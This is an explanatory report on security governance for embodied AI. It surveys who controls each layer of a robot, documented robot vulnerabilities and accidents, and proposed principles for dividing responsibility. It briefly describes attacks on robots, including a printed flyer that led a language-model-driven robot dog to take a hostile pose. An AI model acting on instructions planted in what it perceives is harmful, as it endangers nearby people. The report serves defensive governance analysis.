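# Security governance for embodied AI: who is responsible when robots fail or are attacked

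## What is embodied AI, and who has a hand in its security?

Embodied artificial intelligence (embodied AI) is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine body. Humanoids, warehouse robots, robot dogs and care robots can all be examples. A faulty chatbot produces a bad answer, but one of these machines can break someone's arm if it has a fault or an intruder takes control of it. Security governance is the set of principles, rules and working arrangements that determine who must keep intruders out, who must limit the damage when one gets in, and who is accountable to anyone injured. Assigning these responsibilities is difficult largely because a robot is seldom the work of one company.

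The term "embodied AI" is loose. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, concede that it is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from older robotics. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, use it more strictly, for agents whose learned intelligence works in a closed loop. Such an agent senses its surroundings, reasons about them, acts, and then senses what the action changed. Many robots do not meet that definition. A welding arm that repeats one stored path, for example, will follow the same path even if a car body arrives ten centimetres out of place.

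Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, place the welding arm in an early generation of robots that follow fixed programs. Later robots used explicit mathematical models of their own limbs and surroundings to compute routes and avoid collisions, but they could not identify the objects around them. The newest robots use foundation models, large neural networks trained on very broad data, to turn an open-ended instruction into action. This makes them useful outside a cage but hard to secure, since nobody can list in advance everything that people might tell or show them.

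A software-only agent can reason but has no body. It can book the wrong flight or delete the wrong file, and the harm may be serious, but it can't physically injure anyone unless a person or another system acts on its error. A robot's error can cause injury directly. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence: a wrongly identified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan, then to a dangerous movement. For this reason, the engineers in the panel discussion recorded in *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) wanted people to treat embodied AI as a complete system rather than a standalone model; testing only the model leaves most of the machine unexamined.

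### One command and the parties behind it

In July 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed its models controlling another company's humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2. One request was for the robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

The path starts at the sensors, meaning the cameras, microphones and joint gauges that turn the state of the room into data. The manufacturer, the company that makes the robot or sells it under its own name, chooses and calibrates them. An integrator, which combines a robot with tools, software and a site to make a working installation, often adds more sensors, such as a floor scanner that detects approaching people.

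The images and the request then go to an AI model from a model provider, in this case Google. The model takes in pictures and language together and also does the planning. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, uses the example of putting an apple in a bowl. The model splits the task into locating, grasping and placing, and carries out the steps by calling functions that the developer has supplied for that robot or by running code that the model has generated. Google controls the model's training, while the manufacturer or integrator controls the list of functions. Drawing up that list is a security decision. If it contains no function for raising the robot's speed limit, a request cannot raise the limit through a function call, however it is worded.

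Another model converts each step into movement, and the motor controller, which normally comes from the robot's manufacturer, turns that movement into commands the joints can physically follow. All these parts exchange messages through connecting software called middleware. Much of it is open source, so commands may pass through a package that volunteers wrote, with no supplier under contract for it.

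A safety controller, separate from the AI model and much simpler, should check a robot's movements. It monitors speed, position and distance to people, and slows or stops the motors at a set limit regardless of what the model has commanded. The manufacturer usually builds it, and the integrator sets the limits for the site. Google's robotics models can also detect a person entering the work area and stop, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this as ongoing research and disclaims any guaranteed safety rating for it. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that the protective layer should not depend on the AI being right. It calls for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical brake for when the AI fails.

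The cloud service may run the AI model, store the robot's memory and collect telemetry (ongoing data about the machine's condition). Updates arrive over the same kind of connection, and one bad update can reach a whole fleet. The robot's owner does not always choose when to update. Google withdrew version 1.6 of its robot reasoning model on 31 August 2026 and told developers to switch to version 2. Developers make the switch by changing a model name in the code, but this gives the robot a different planner. Google also offers a movement model that runs on the robot itself without a network connection, although someone still has to update it.

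The operator, the organisation that uses the robot and controls its daily running, handles the rest. It decides who may give the robot commands, which network the robot joins, who can be near it, and whether to install updates.

These parties divide the work largely by contract, and the model provider's terms pass it to the developer. Google tells developers that "it is your responsibility to maintain a safe environment around the robot". In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's fact sheet, Google DeepMind forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transport and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, that covers much of what a full-sized humanoid could do near people. Such terms bind the developer who accepts them but not a nurse or a packer who has never seen them, and whether they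 shift liability for an injury is a separate question. After a summit in Singapore, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, similarly reported that responsibility is split among developers, robot makers, chip suppliers, infrastructure operators and platform companies, and that the boundaries between product, software and infrastructure liability blur.

### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever its cause. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to misuse, hijack, disable or spy through a system. Engineers have often used "safety" more narrowly, to cover only random faults and accidents. Feng and colleagues point out that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

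Suppose the safety controller on a packing-line robot arm limits it to 250 millimetres per second whenever a floor scanner detects a person nearby. If the scanner fails without warning, the controller doesn't slow the arm, which hits a worker's shoulder at full speed. The arm could hit the worker just as hard with a working scanner if someone had logged in overnight through a remote-maintenance account and changed the limit to 1,500. Both are safety failures, but the second was caused by a security failure.

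Safety and security are worth keeping apart, even when the injury is the same, mainly because they need different precautions. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering body IEEE, explains that protective functions are usually graded by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. This suits random faults, and a spare scanner helps against them because two scanners rarely fail in the same hour. Attacks have no such rate. An intruder can choose the moment, and one who can change a setting can probably change its duplicate as well. To guard against intruders, the packing line needs access controls, authenticated updates and prompt repair of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The repairs have to go on for years, because people keep finding new weaknesses even in a machine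 that has not changed. Without an audit log, a protected record of commands, software versions, decisions and interventions, an investigator might never learn whether a fault or an attack caused the injury.

Every step of the command path is open to both kinds of trouble.

| Step | Party usually in control | A fault | An attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Manufacturer, integrator | A stray reflection hides an obstacle | Someone aims a laser to hide it |
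| AI model and planner | Model provider | The model misreads a cluttered scene | A planted sign changes the task |
| Motor controller | Manufacturer | A worn joint overshoots | Altered software overdrives the joint |
| Safety controller | Manufacturer, integrator | The controller misses a signal from the scanner | An intruder raises the speed limit |
| Cloud and updates | Cloud service, manufacturer, model provider | The connection drops in mid-task | A tampered update reaches the fleet |
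| Site and accounts | Operator | A visitor wanders into the work area | A former employee uses an old password |

### Why switching off may not help

If an intruder gets into an office laptop, switching it off makes it harmless, though someone may lose an afternoon's work. A fixed robot arm can be stopped in nearly the same way, and Prather and Keller describe brakes on and power off as its conventional safe state. A humanoid, however, has to keep adjusting its balance to stay upright, so it may topple even with every joint locked. Current models average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and the study group warns that a falling one could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, whose scope includes machines that could become unstable without power.

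Carrying a load adds to the danger. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that a machine not drop what it is holding when it loses power or its network connection. An emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. A machine does not need an emergency stop if the device would not lessen the risk. Any emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

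Suppose a care robot has lifted a patient halfway out of bed when the hospital's security team notices an intruder in its software. (Prather and Keller count this kind of lift among future uses, beyond the present standard for robots that work alongside people.) Cutting the power may drop the patient. Locking the joints leaves the patient hanging until a nurse arrives. Disconnecting the network shuts out a remote intruder, but if the planner runs in the cloud, the robot loses it mid-lift. Letting the robot finish means trusting a computer that the intruder may control. The least bad option is probably to lower the patient slowly, using a part of the system that the intruder cannot reach and that somebody designed and tested well beforehand. Even then, the extra movements that bring a robot to a stable position can create new hazards, as Prather and Keller observe of humanoids already in motion.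 Human override, a person's ability to stop a robot or take over from it in time to matter, therefore requires more than an off switch.

### What "responsible" means

After the accident on the packing line, a manager might say that the integrator was responsible. This could mean that the integrator had a duty to prevent the harm, for instance by closing the remote-maintenance account once the installation was finished. It could also mean that the integrator has to pay for the worker's treatment and lost wages, or that it has to explain what happened by producing records and answering questions from the worker, a regulator or a court.

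Different parties may carry different parts of this. For example, the operator may have agreed to manage the accounts and neglected them, while the manufacturer is legally liable for the damage and only the cloud service holds the login records that would explain what happened that night. An insurer may pay even though it had no duty to prevent the harm. The intruder is also to blame, but the injured person can't recover the cost of surgery from someone nobody can find. Perlo and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ by mistake, and ask who is to blame and how to collect damages. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. Some proposals try to close such gaps by spreading accountability along the supply chain.

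Negligence and strict liability are older legal terms for when a party has to pay for harm. Negligence means, roughly, that a party owed others reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused harm as a result. To prove it, the worker has to show what a careful integrator would have done, which is difficult while good practice for such robots is still forming. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, but in a typical product case the worker still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

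Conformity assessment is the check, by the manufacturer or an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Passing it does not by itself decide who pays if the robot later hurts someone. But it does make it important to know who the manufacturer is, which legally depends on what a company does. Under the European Union's machinery law, a firm that has robots made elsewhere and markets them under its own name is a manufacturer. So is a firm that builds a robot and puts it into service for its own use, which means that a warehouse company that builds its own robots could be both manufacturer and operator.

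### Principles, laws, standards and controls

A governance principle is a general statement of what should happen and, ideally, who is responsible for making it happen. One example is "A person must be able to stop the robot in time." A principle isn't binding on its own, but a law can turn it into an obligation that a public authority enforces, as the machinery law's clauses on emergency stops do. A standard is a technical document, written by an expert committee, that gives companies a measurable way to put the principle into practice. Companies follow it by choice unless a law or a contract makes it binding. Prather and Keller cite ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, which typically requires functions that protect against the highest risks to meet performance level d, a grade that sets a permitted range for the probability of dangerous failure. A technical control is the safeguard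 in the machine itself, such as the red stop button, its wiring, and the circuit that stops the motors.

For a fixed arm these fit together reasonably well. The same principle applies to a humanoid, and an engineer can install a button. But in September 2025 Prather and Keller found no test method for validating a robot's ability to keep or recover its balance as a safety function, so a manufacturer could fit the button and still have no agreed way to show that pressing it is safe. The ISO draft is still with its committee, and it covers only workplaces that keep the public out or restrict its access. It does not cover household, medical or military robots.

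## How have robots been attacked, and how have they failed?

Most of what the public knows about attacks on robots comes from security researchers. They typically buy a robot, find a way into it, tell the manufacturer, and publish the details some months later. Their work shows what an intruder could do to robots already on the market. Accident investigations provide better evidence of how robots have harmed people, and those accidents usually involve no intruder.

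### A humanoid within Bluetooth range

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Both give an attacker root access, meaning full administrative control, to the computer that runs the robot's movement, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The flaws are listed as CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

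An intruder must be on the same local network as the robot to use the first flaw. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). An intruder can use the second from anywhere in Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password. The robot would send its secret key to any nearby device, encrypted so that only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. But the service decrypted the key for anyone with an ordinary Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. With the key and some further bugs in the robot's own software, Laflamme gained full control.

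The demonstration used real robots and injured nobody. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do next, including spying through the cameras and microphones and switching off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could pass the attack to another, but tried this with only two robots in one room. Paganini writes that any G1 within range was open to attack. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), is narrower and covers EDU firmware, the robot's built-in software, up to version 1.5.2. The Hacker News found no confirmation that the flaws affect other Unitree models.

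Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May, and Unitree closed it in July, about two months after the report. Laflamme praised the company's response, and Unitree paid a reward. But at the time of publication, the cloud route still worked for an account linked to the target robot and for anyone who already had that robot's key. The bugs inside the robot needed new firmware, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not verify that any version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked.

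Unitree makes the robot and runs the cloud service, so it was the party that could have prevented both flaws. An operator could have kept most people from reaching the first flaw by putting the robot on a separate network, but could have done very little about the Bluetooth connection and nothing about the missing check on Unitree's servers.

This was not the first such flaw. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way to take over four Unitree models, including the G1, through the Bluetooth feature that sets up a robot's Wi-Fi. That attack could also spread from robot to robot, according to *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, a report from IEEE's robotics society (IEEE RAS). *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) had described two flaws in Unitree's Go2 robot dog in February, and another Go2 flaw followed in October. A US import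 restriction cites flaws of this kind. It is hard to tell from these disclosures whether Unitree's robots are less secure than others, because Unitree's are comparatively cheap and more researchers can afford to take one apart.

### Household robots and other people's homes

The vacuum cleaner cases involve far more machines. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer who wanted to steer a new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller, used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Azdoufal then extracted the digital token that proved ownership of that one vacuum. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers accepted the token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could have watched live video from strangers' homes, listened through the microphones and assembled floor plans.

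Azdoufal had not set out to break into anything, and he reported the flaw to The Verge, a technology news site. But the flaw had exposed working robots in private homes. DJI wrote in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its staff found the problem in late January and that two outside researchers then reported it as well. A spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had fixed the flaw, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reachable, including the journalist's own. DroneXL (2026) reported that the first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers. A separate flaw, which let a user see a vacuum's camera stream without entering its PIN, stayed open until late February. DJI paid $30,000 for one of the discoveries, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

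SharkNinja, which makes Shark vacuums, was slower to deal with a similar mistake. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 extracted the digital certificate from one Shark vacuum and found that it could be used to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. On a second vacuum, also tokay0's own, this gave access to the live camera. The method could also expose stored home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. Over 24 hours, tokay0 counted about 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those devices replied to a probe. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* says that tokay0 only observed these devices responding and did not test or compromise them.

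Tokay0 reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March. The company acknowledged the report on 12 March, was still reviewing it in late April, and then missed its own target of 10 July. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July, after tokay0 had gone public. The repair took twenty weeks, although SharkNinja could make it entirely on its own cloud account, without touching the vacuums.

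Unitree, DJI and SharkNinja all made roughly the same error. Their servers checked that a caller had a valid credential but not which robot the credential was for. Owners could not have seen or corrected the error, and a strong password would not have helped. But because the check runs on the company's servers, the company can protect every machine at once by fixing it.

In May 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, drove them around and shouted racist abuse through their speakers, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation later reported. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other websites. If so, customers could have prevented the intrusions by using a different password for each site, or Ecovacs could have done so by requiring a second proof of identity. The intrusions frightened people and violated their privacy, but an intruder controlling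 a two-metre humanoid could also injure them.

### A robot dog that strangers could steer

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the US company Ghost Robotics. In July 2026 Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published three serious flaws that three Spanish researchers had found in the robot's control app (*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, 2026). Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. An intruder with an altered app could join a session in progress without the operator noticing. Someone on the local network could also cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control.

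The last of these prevents a human from overriding the robot. The institute lists no malicious use of any of the three flaws and no fix for them, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still found no fix in December. The advisory gives no date for the first warning to Ghost Robotics. The company could have prevented all this by requiring a login and protecting the messages between app and robot. Until it does, an operator can only guard the Wi-Fi network closely.

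All these attacks go through accounts, networks and ordinary software. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will keep favouring such routes, especially login credentials, cloud services and update channels. Attackers can also manipulate what the robot perceives, as in the case Ahmed (2026) reports in *PhantomTac Attack Tricks Robots Into Dropping or Crushing Objects*. Researchers have also made robots controlled by language models accept harmful instructions. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration in which a printed flyer made a robot dog raise its fists instead of making a heart sign.

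### Injuries without an attacker

On 18 June 2016 a production line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker, went into the robot's enclosure with colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, and she died of her injuries. US law required the company to have workers lock out the power first, which means switching it off and padlocking the switch so that neither a person nor an automatic restart can turn it back on. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking that rule. The court fined the company $500,000 and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution.

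Ajin operated the robot, a conventional industrial machine with no foundation model, and no attacker was involved. A padlock would have prevented the death. The case shows why hacking should not get all the attention, since a robot can kill someone while working as its designers intended if the people who run the site let workers stand in its path.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in another car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the woman. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but in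 this case it was safer to stay still.

The human driver, who fled, caused the first impact. Cruise was responsible for preventing the dragging because it developed the driving software and operated the cars.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met officials from California's motor vehicle department that day and described the first impact but did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. The department replied that it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had then described the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's written reports to the federal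 road safety agency had also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay that agency $1.5 million, and it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

### Why an attack can look like a malfunction

Cruise had detailed recordings, and investigators could eventually establish second by second what the car had done. Investigators of many other robot accidents might have much less evidence. On the packing line, an intruder who restored the old speed limit before leaving would leave the same settings as a failed scanner would. An investigator who then found a slightly unreliable scanner would have a plausible explanation and little reason to look for another.

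Audit logs could help distinguish an attack from a failure, but only if they record the right information and survive the attack. An intruder with root access, as on the G1, can usually delete or rewrite any log stored on the same computer. On a robot that accepts commands without a login, like the Vision 60, a log may show that a command arrived but not who sent it. If an intruder shares the operator's session, the operator may be blamed for the intruder's commands. Evidence may also be scattered among several companies, with login records at the cloud service, network records at the operator and motor data at the manufacturer. Some of it may expire within days, before anyone suspects an attack.

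Without logs, a manufacturer could also blame hackers for harm caused by a defect in its product, and the injured person would have no way to disprove it. One remedy is to store a protected copy of the log away from the robot. The Cruise case suggests that this isn't enough if the company alone decides what investigators see.

### How common are attacks?

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. VicOne, a security firm, helped build it. The group assessed 1,134 records, with data up to 16 November, and sorted them partly by how close an attacker has to get. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 897 of them, or 79.1%, over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight required someone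 to touch the hardware.

The 79.1% figure mostly describes drones and AI software, since only 255 of the records concern robots specifically. It also combines Bluetooth attacks, which require the attacker to be nearby, with attacks that can be launched from any distance. Of the 255 robot records, the group found that an attacker could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. It judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, and stressed that this was its own analysis rather than a count of attacks.

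The figures on repairs are probably more worrying. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records, just under half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the rest may have unconfirmed fixes, as with the G1's September firmware, but the gap is still wide, and a robot can stay in service for years.

Each record describes a weakness, so these numbers don't measure how often robots are attacked. A flaw in a robot that sold fifty units counts as much as one in a robot vacuum that sold a million. The records also depend on which products researchers chose to examine, so a product with no entries may be secure or may never have been examined.

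There is much less evidence that criminals have used such flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) found that the second G1 flaw was not listed at the time. Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities* counts 34 published flaws since 2020 in software from Open Robotics, whose middleware many robots use. Working attack code is public for 22 of them, yet none is in CISA's catalogue.

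Vulnerability catalogues that list no known exploitation offer only limited reassurance. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) marks October's critical Go2 flaw "Not known to be exploited", but it uses data gathered less than half an hour after the flaw was published. The catalogues also miss attacks that don't need a flaw. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* (2025) rates exploitation of one Bluetooth weakness as proof of concept only. That may well be right for that weakness, but intruders had already hijacked Ecovacs vacuums, apparently using only old passwords. If a robot keeps no usable log, its owner may never learn that there was an attack to report.

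None of the intrusions described here is known to have physically injured anyone. The people who broke into the G1, the Romo and the Shark vacuums were researchers or curious owners, and the Ecovacs intruders, who did mean harm, controlled a small machine with no arms. The claim that hacked robots will hurt people is therefore an inference from the facts that intruders can take control of these machines and that some of them are heavy enough to injure someone. That inference is sound enough to justify requiring a login on a robot dog, but insurers and regulators can't use it to estimate how many such injuries to expect next year.

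Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones, because attacks are getting easier. When the security firm IOActive studied robots nine years earlier, attackers needed at least some specialist knowledge of how robots fit together. IOActive (2026) now thinks that barrier is gone because AI tools can supply the knowledge. The firm sells security testing and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Azdoufal's case supports it. He reached nearly 7,000 vacuums with an AI coding assistant while trying to get a game controller to work.

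## What governance principles have been proposed?

"Embodied artificial intelligence security and governance", by the Chinese researchers Xu Wenyuan, Ji Xiaoyu, Yan Chen and Cheng Yushi, proposes a framework for the security of embodied AI. It appeared in a special column on AI and public security in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences* (Volume 40, Issue 3, 2025). The framework has three domains. Roughly, the information domain is software, models and data, the physical domain is the machine and its surroundings, and the social domain is the people and institutions that a robot affects. The framework also distinguishes between the security of the robot itself, of its interactions, and of its applications.

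Some of the attacks described earlier show the difference. The missing login on the Vision 60 robot dog is a weakness in the robot itself. The flyer that made another robot dog raise its fists worked through an interaction, because the robot treated the printed words as an instruction. Application security concerns what people use the robot for. Someone could still use a patrol robot with no flaws to follow and film a particular person.

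The article's abstract mentions governance principles and measures to accompany the framework but does not list them. The framework is useful for identifying where problems can start, but it does not specify who must address them.

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and others, who wrote five non-binding principles of robotics. The principles were addressed to the people who design, build and use robots, unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which were rules for the robots themselves. The group regarded robots as tools and products that should be safe and secure by design, and humans as the responsible agents. Its fifth principle was that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, perhaps from a register like the one for cars.

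*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues), the outcome of a 2023 seminar in Germany, likewise puts the responsibility on humans, but spreads it over governments, funders, researchers, companies and citizens, from a robot's design to its disposal. It also cites a distinction between several responsibility gaps. For example, there may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody who has to account for it in public, or nobody who felt bound to prevent it. A register could help with public accountability but would do little for prevention, since the DJI and Shark vacuums had flaws even though their makers were known.

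### Limits on what a robot may do

More recent proposals try to prevent harm by restricting the robot. In July 2025 the China Computer Federation, a professional society, published the conclusions of a meeting of more than twenty researchers and engineers, including the technical director of Unitree. 陆, 黄 and colleagues (2025), in *具身智能安全*, report an agreement that designers should settle early on what a robot needs to do in each task and set explicit limits on its capabilities. (Xu co-chaired the meeting and Ji spoke at it, so its conclusions are not independent of their article.)

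A hospital robot that carries linen, for example, has to open doors and push a trolley, but it doesn't need to run or lift 80 kilograms. If its motors are too weak to run or lift that much, it can't do either after a software fault, a misunderstood request or a hack. A limit set only in software gives less protection, because an intruder may be able to change it.

Ji made a similar argument about sensors. Attackers can use sound, light or electromagnetic signals to feed a robot false readings, and Ji would rather build protection into the sensor than add it later, comparing this to editing genes instead of giving a vaccine. The participants also wanted separate tests for models that run on the robot. Engineers have to compress a large model to fit it into a small computer, and researchers have not studied well enough how this affects its safety. A good test result for the original model might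 therefore not hold for the compressed version. The report also covers other topics, including levels of risk in factories and a call for domestic supply chains.

AI Alliance Russia, an association of technology companies, has its own version of these limits in *Guiding principles for General-Purpose Robots*. It asks developers to keep robots strictly within predefined, lawful instructions from the owner or operator, provide an emergency shutdown that the user can reach, and take measures against the shutdown's side effects, such as a robot falling on someone. The shutdown clause is sensible, but the clause on instructions is harder to apply to robots with foundation models, because people buy them so that they don't have to define every instruction beforehand. Limiting a robot's force, speed and territory is probably easier than limiting what people may ask of it.

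Perlo and colleagues want a public authority to enforce such limits. National bodies would require robots to pass safety evaluations before public use. Each robot would have a model card describing its training, its safety results and the settings it was designed for, and the law could then confine the robot to those settings. The tests would be stricter for an autonomous limousine than for a toy. Auditors would check the manufacturers and developers, and robots might have to broadcast their identity as drones do in the United States. Perlo and colleagues leave open whether a national laboratory or private companies should do the testing.

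*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that what a healthcare robot is allowed to do should depend on whether its failures are recoverable, as well as on its skill. Before allowing an action, a hospital should ask whether staff could detect and interrupt each credible failure, whether they could reverse or treat the harm, and whether the consequences would stay within bounds. For example, a robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed would fail the interruption test unless it had a safe way to lower the patient. The hospital would then have to restrict the action, have the robot redesigned, or refuse to allow the action. This approach is useful for security because it doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely an attack is. The framework is still conceptual, and Liu and Liu say it needs empirical validation.

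The magazine 新民周刊 (2025) describes governance guidelines for humanoid robots that Shanghai opened for signature in 2024. It also quotes the scholar Yang Qingfeng, who objects to treating humanoids purely as tools and would rather see them as a "potential other". Yang accepts some rigid ethical settings but would not restrict a robot's capacity to evolve, and would leave it some room for unsupervised learning. The Russian principles, by contrast, classify robots as tools and property. Unsupervised learning is a problem for security because a robot's behavior gradually changes from what was tested, and an intruder could influence what it learns. Robots that learn this way will at least need physical limits that learning cannot alter if they are to work near people.

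### Duties that follow control

Someone has to maintain these limits after the sale, and it may not be the company closest to the robot. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, points out that harm often occurs outside the organization that has control. A cloud or model provider can shape what thousands of robots do, while the effects on safety and jobs appear in the warehouses that use them. Liu proposes "stack-level accountability", where the stack is all the layers that make up a working robot, from computing and models to hardware, integration and deployment. Each company would have duties in proportion to the decisions it makes and the controls it holds, rather than every company being liable for everything.

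For this to work, investigators must be able to trace an outcome back through the stack, from what happened on site to the integrator's settings and the exact model version. Liu sees partial models for this in existing practices such as the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a software product. Gong and colleagues similarly sort 96 research papers in their survey, filing each risk under the layer where it enters, even if the damage appears elsewhere. They class a tampered middleware package as a problem in the supporting infrastructure, although it may cause a robot arm to hit someone.

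The most practical proposal is a compliance scheme from three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（一）*, published in July 2026, sets out its four layers: personal privacy, data important to national security or the public interest, the behaviour of models and agents, and the division of responsibility among companies. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, published in September, develops the fourth layer. It says that a company should establish who chose the model, who set the robot's permissions, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the records needed to reconstruct an accident, and that these facts matter more than the labels in a contract.

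陈 and colleagues expect several parties to contribute to the same accident. A model update may change what the robot recognises, the integrator may have removed a safety threshold, and the customer may have enlarged the work area. A company that can't update the model should not be solely responsible for repairing it. A company that can control the robot remotely or override its safety limits should have to approve and record such actions and deal with the incidents that follow. The companies can divide costs and promise cooperation by contract, but they can't contract out of liabilities the law imposes on them.

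The packing line's integrator might keep its remote-maintenance account after installation, under a contract that makes the operator responsible for security. By the reasoning of Han Kun's lawyers, the integrator must still guard the account because it can still raise the arm's speed limit. The lawyers advise companies to cancel a departing supplier's keys, remote accounts and device certificates. They also recommend six linked registers covering matters such as who controls what, which software versions are in use, who may override a safety limit, and who keeps the evidence. Han Kun sells legal advice to robot companies, which gives it a reason to recommend paperwork, but an investigator would need most of this information at the start of an investigation.

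The Russian principles reach a similar result by basing liability on fault. Any developer, manufacturer, user or owner may be liable, depending on the circumstances, and their degree of fault should reflect their influence on the robot's actions and their actual ability to prevent the harm.

All these versions are hard to apply without reliable logs, because nobody may be able to prove who was in control. On a strict reading, a company could also shed duties by giving up control. A manufacturer that stopped issuing updates would have less control over its robots, and so less responsibility for them, just when their owners most needed help. Some duties, such as supplying security updates for a fixed number of years, probably have to apply to manufacturers whether or not they want them.

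### Finding out where the robots are

Liu's larger claim is that authorities will react too late. Liu defines "governance lag" as the delay and the mismatch in capability between a measurable change in the use of robots and a response able to deal with the consequences. Authorities may not know where the robots are or what they do. Even when they know, they may have no institution suited to act, and support may reach the affected workers long after the gains have gone elsewhere. Under Liu's definition, an enforceable duty, a formal review or money that reaches people ends the lag, but an official statement or a preliminary consultation does not.

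Besides stack-level accountability, Liu proposes regular reports from large users, integrators and platform operators in heavily exposed sectors, reviews that start automatically at set thresholds, and standing funds for workers and regions that lose out. In Liu's warehouse example, a review might begin if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while human hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. These figures are illustrative, and Liu has not tested them. Liu acknowledges that there is little direct data on how widely companies use robots with general AI models, so the argument is largely about the future.

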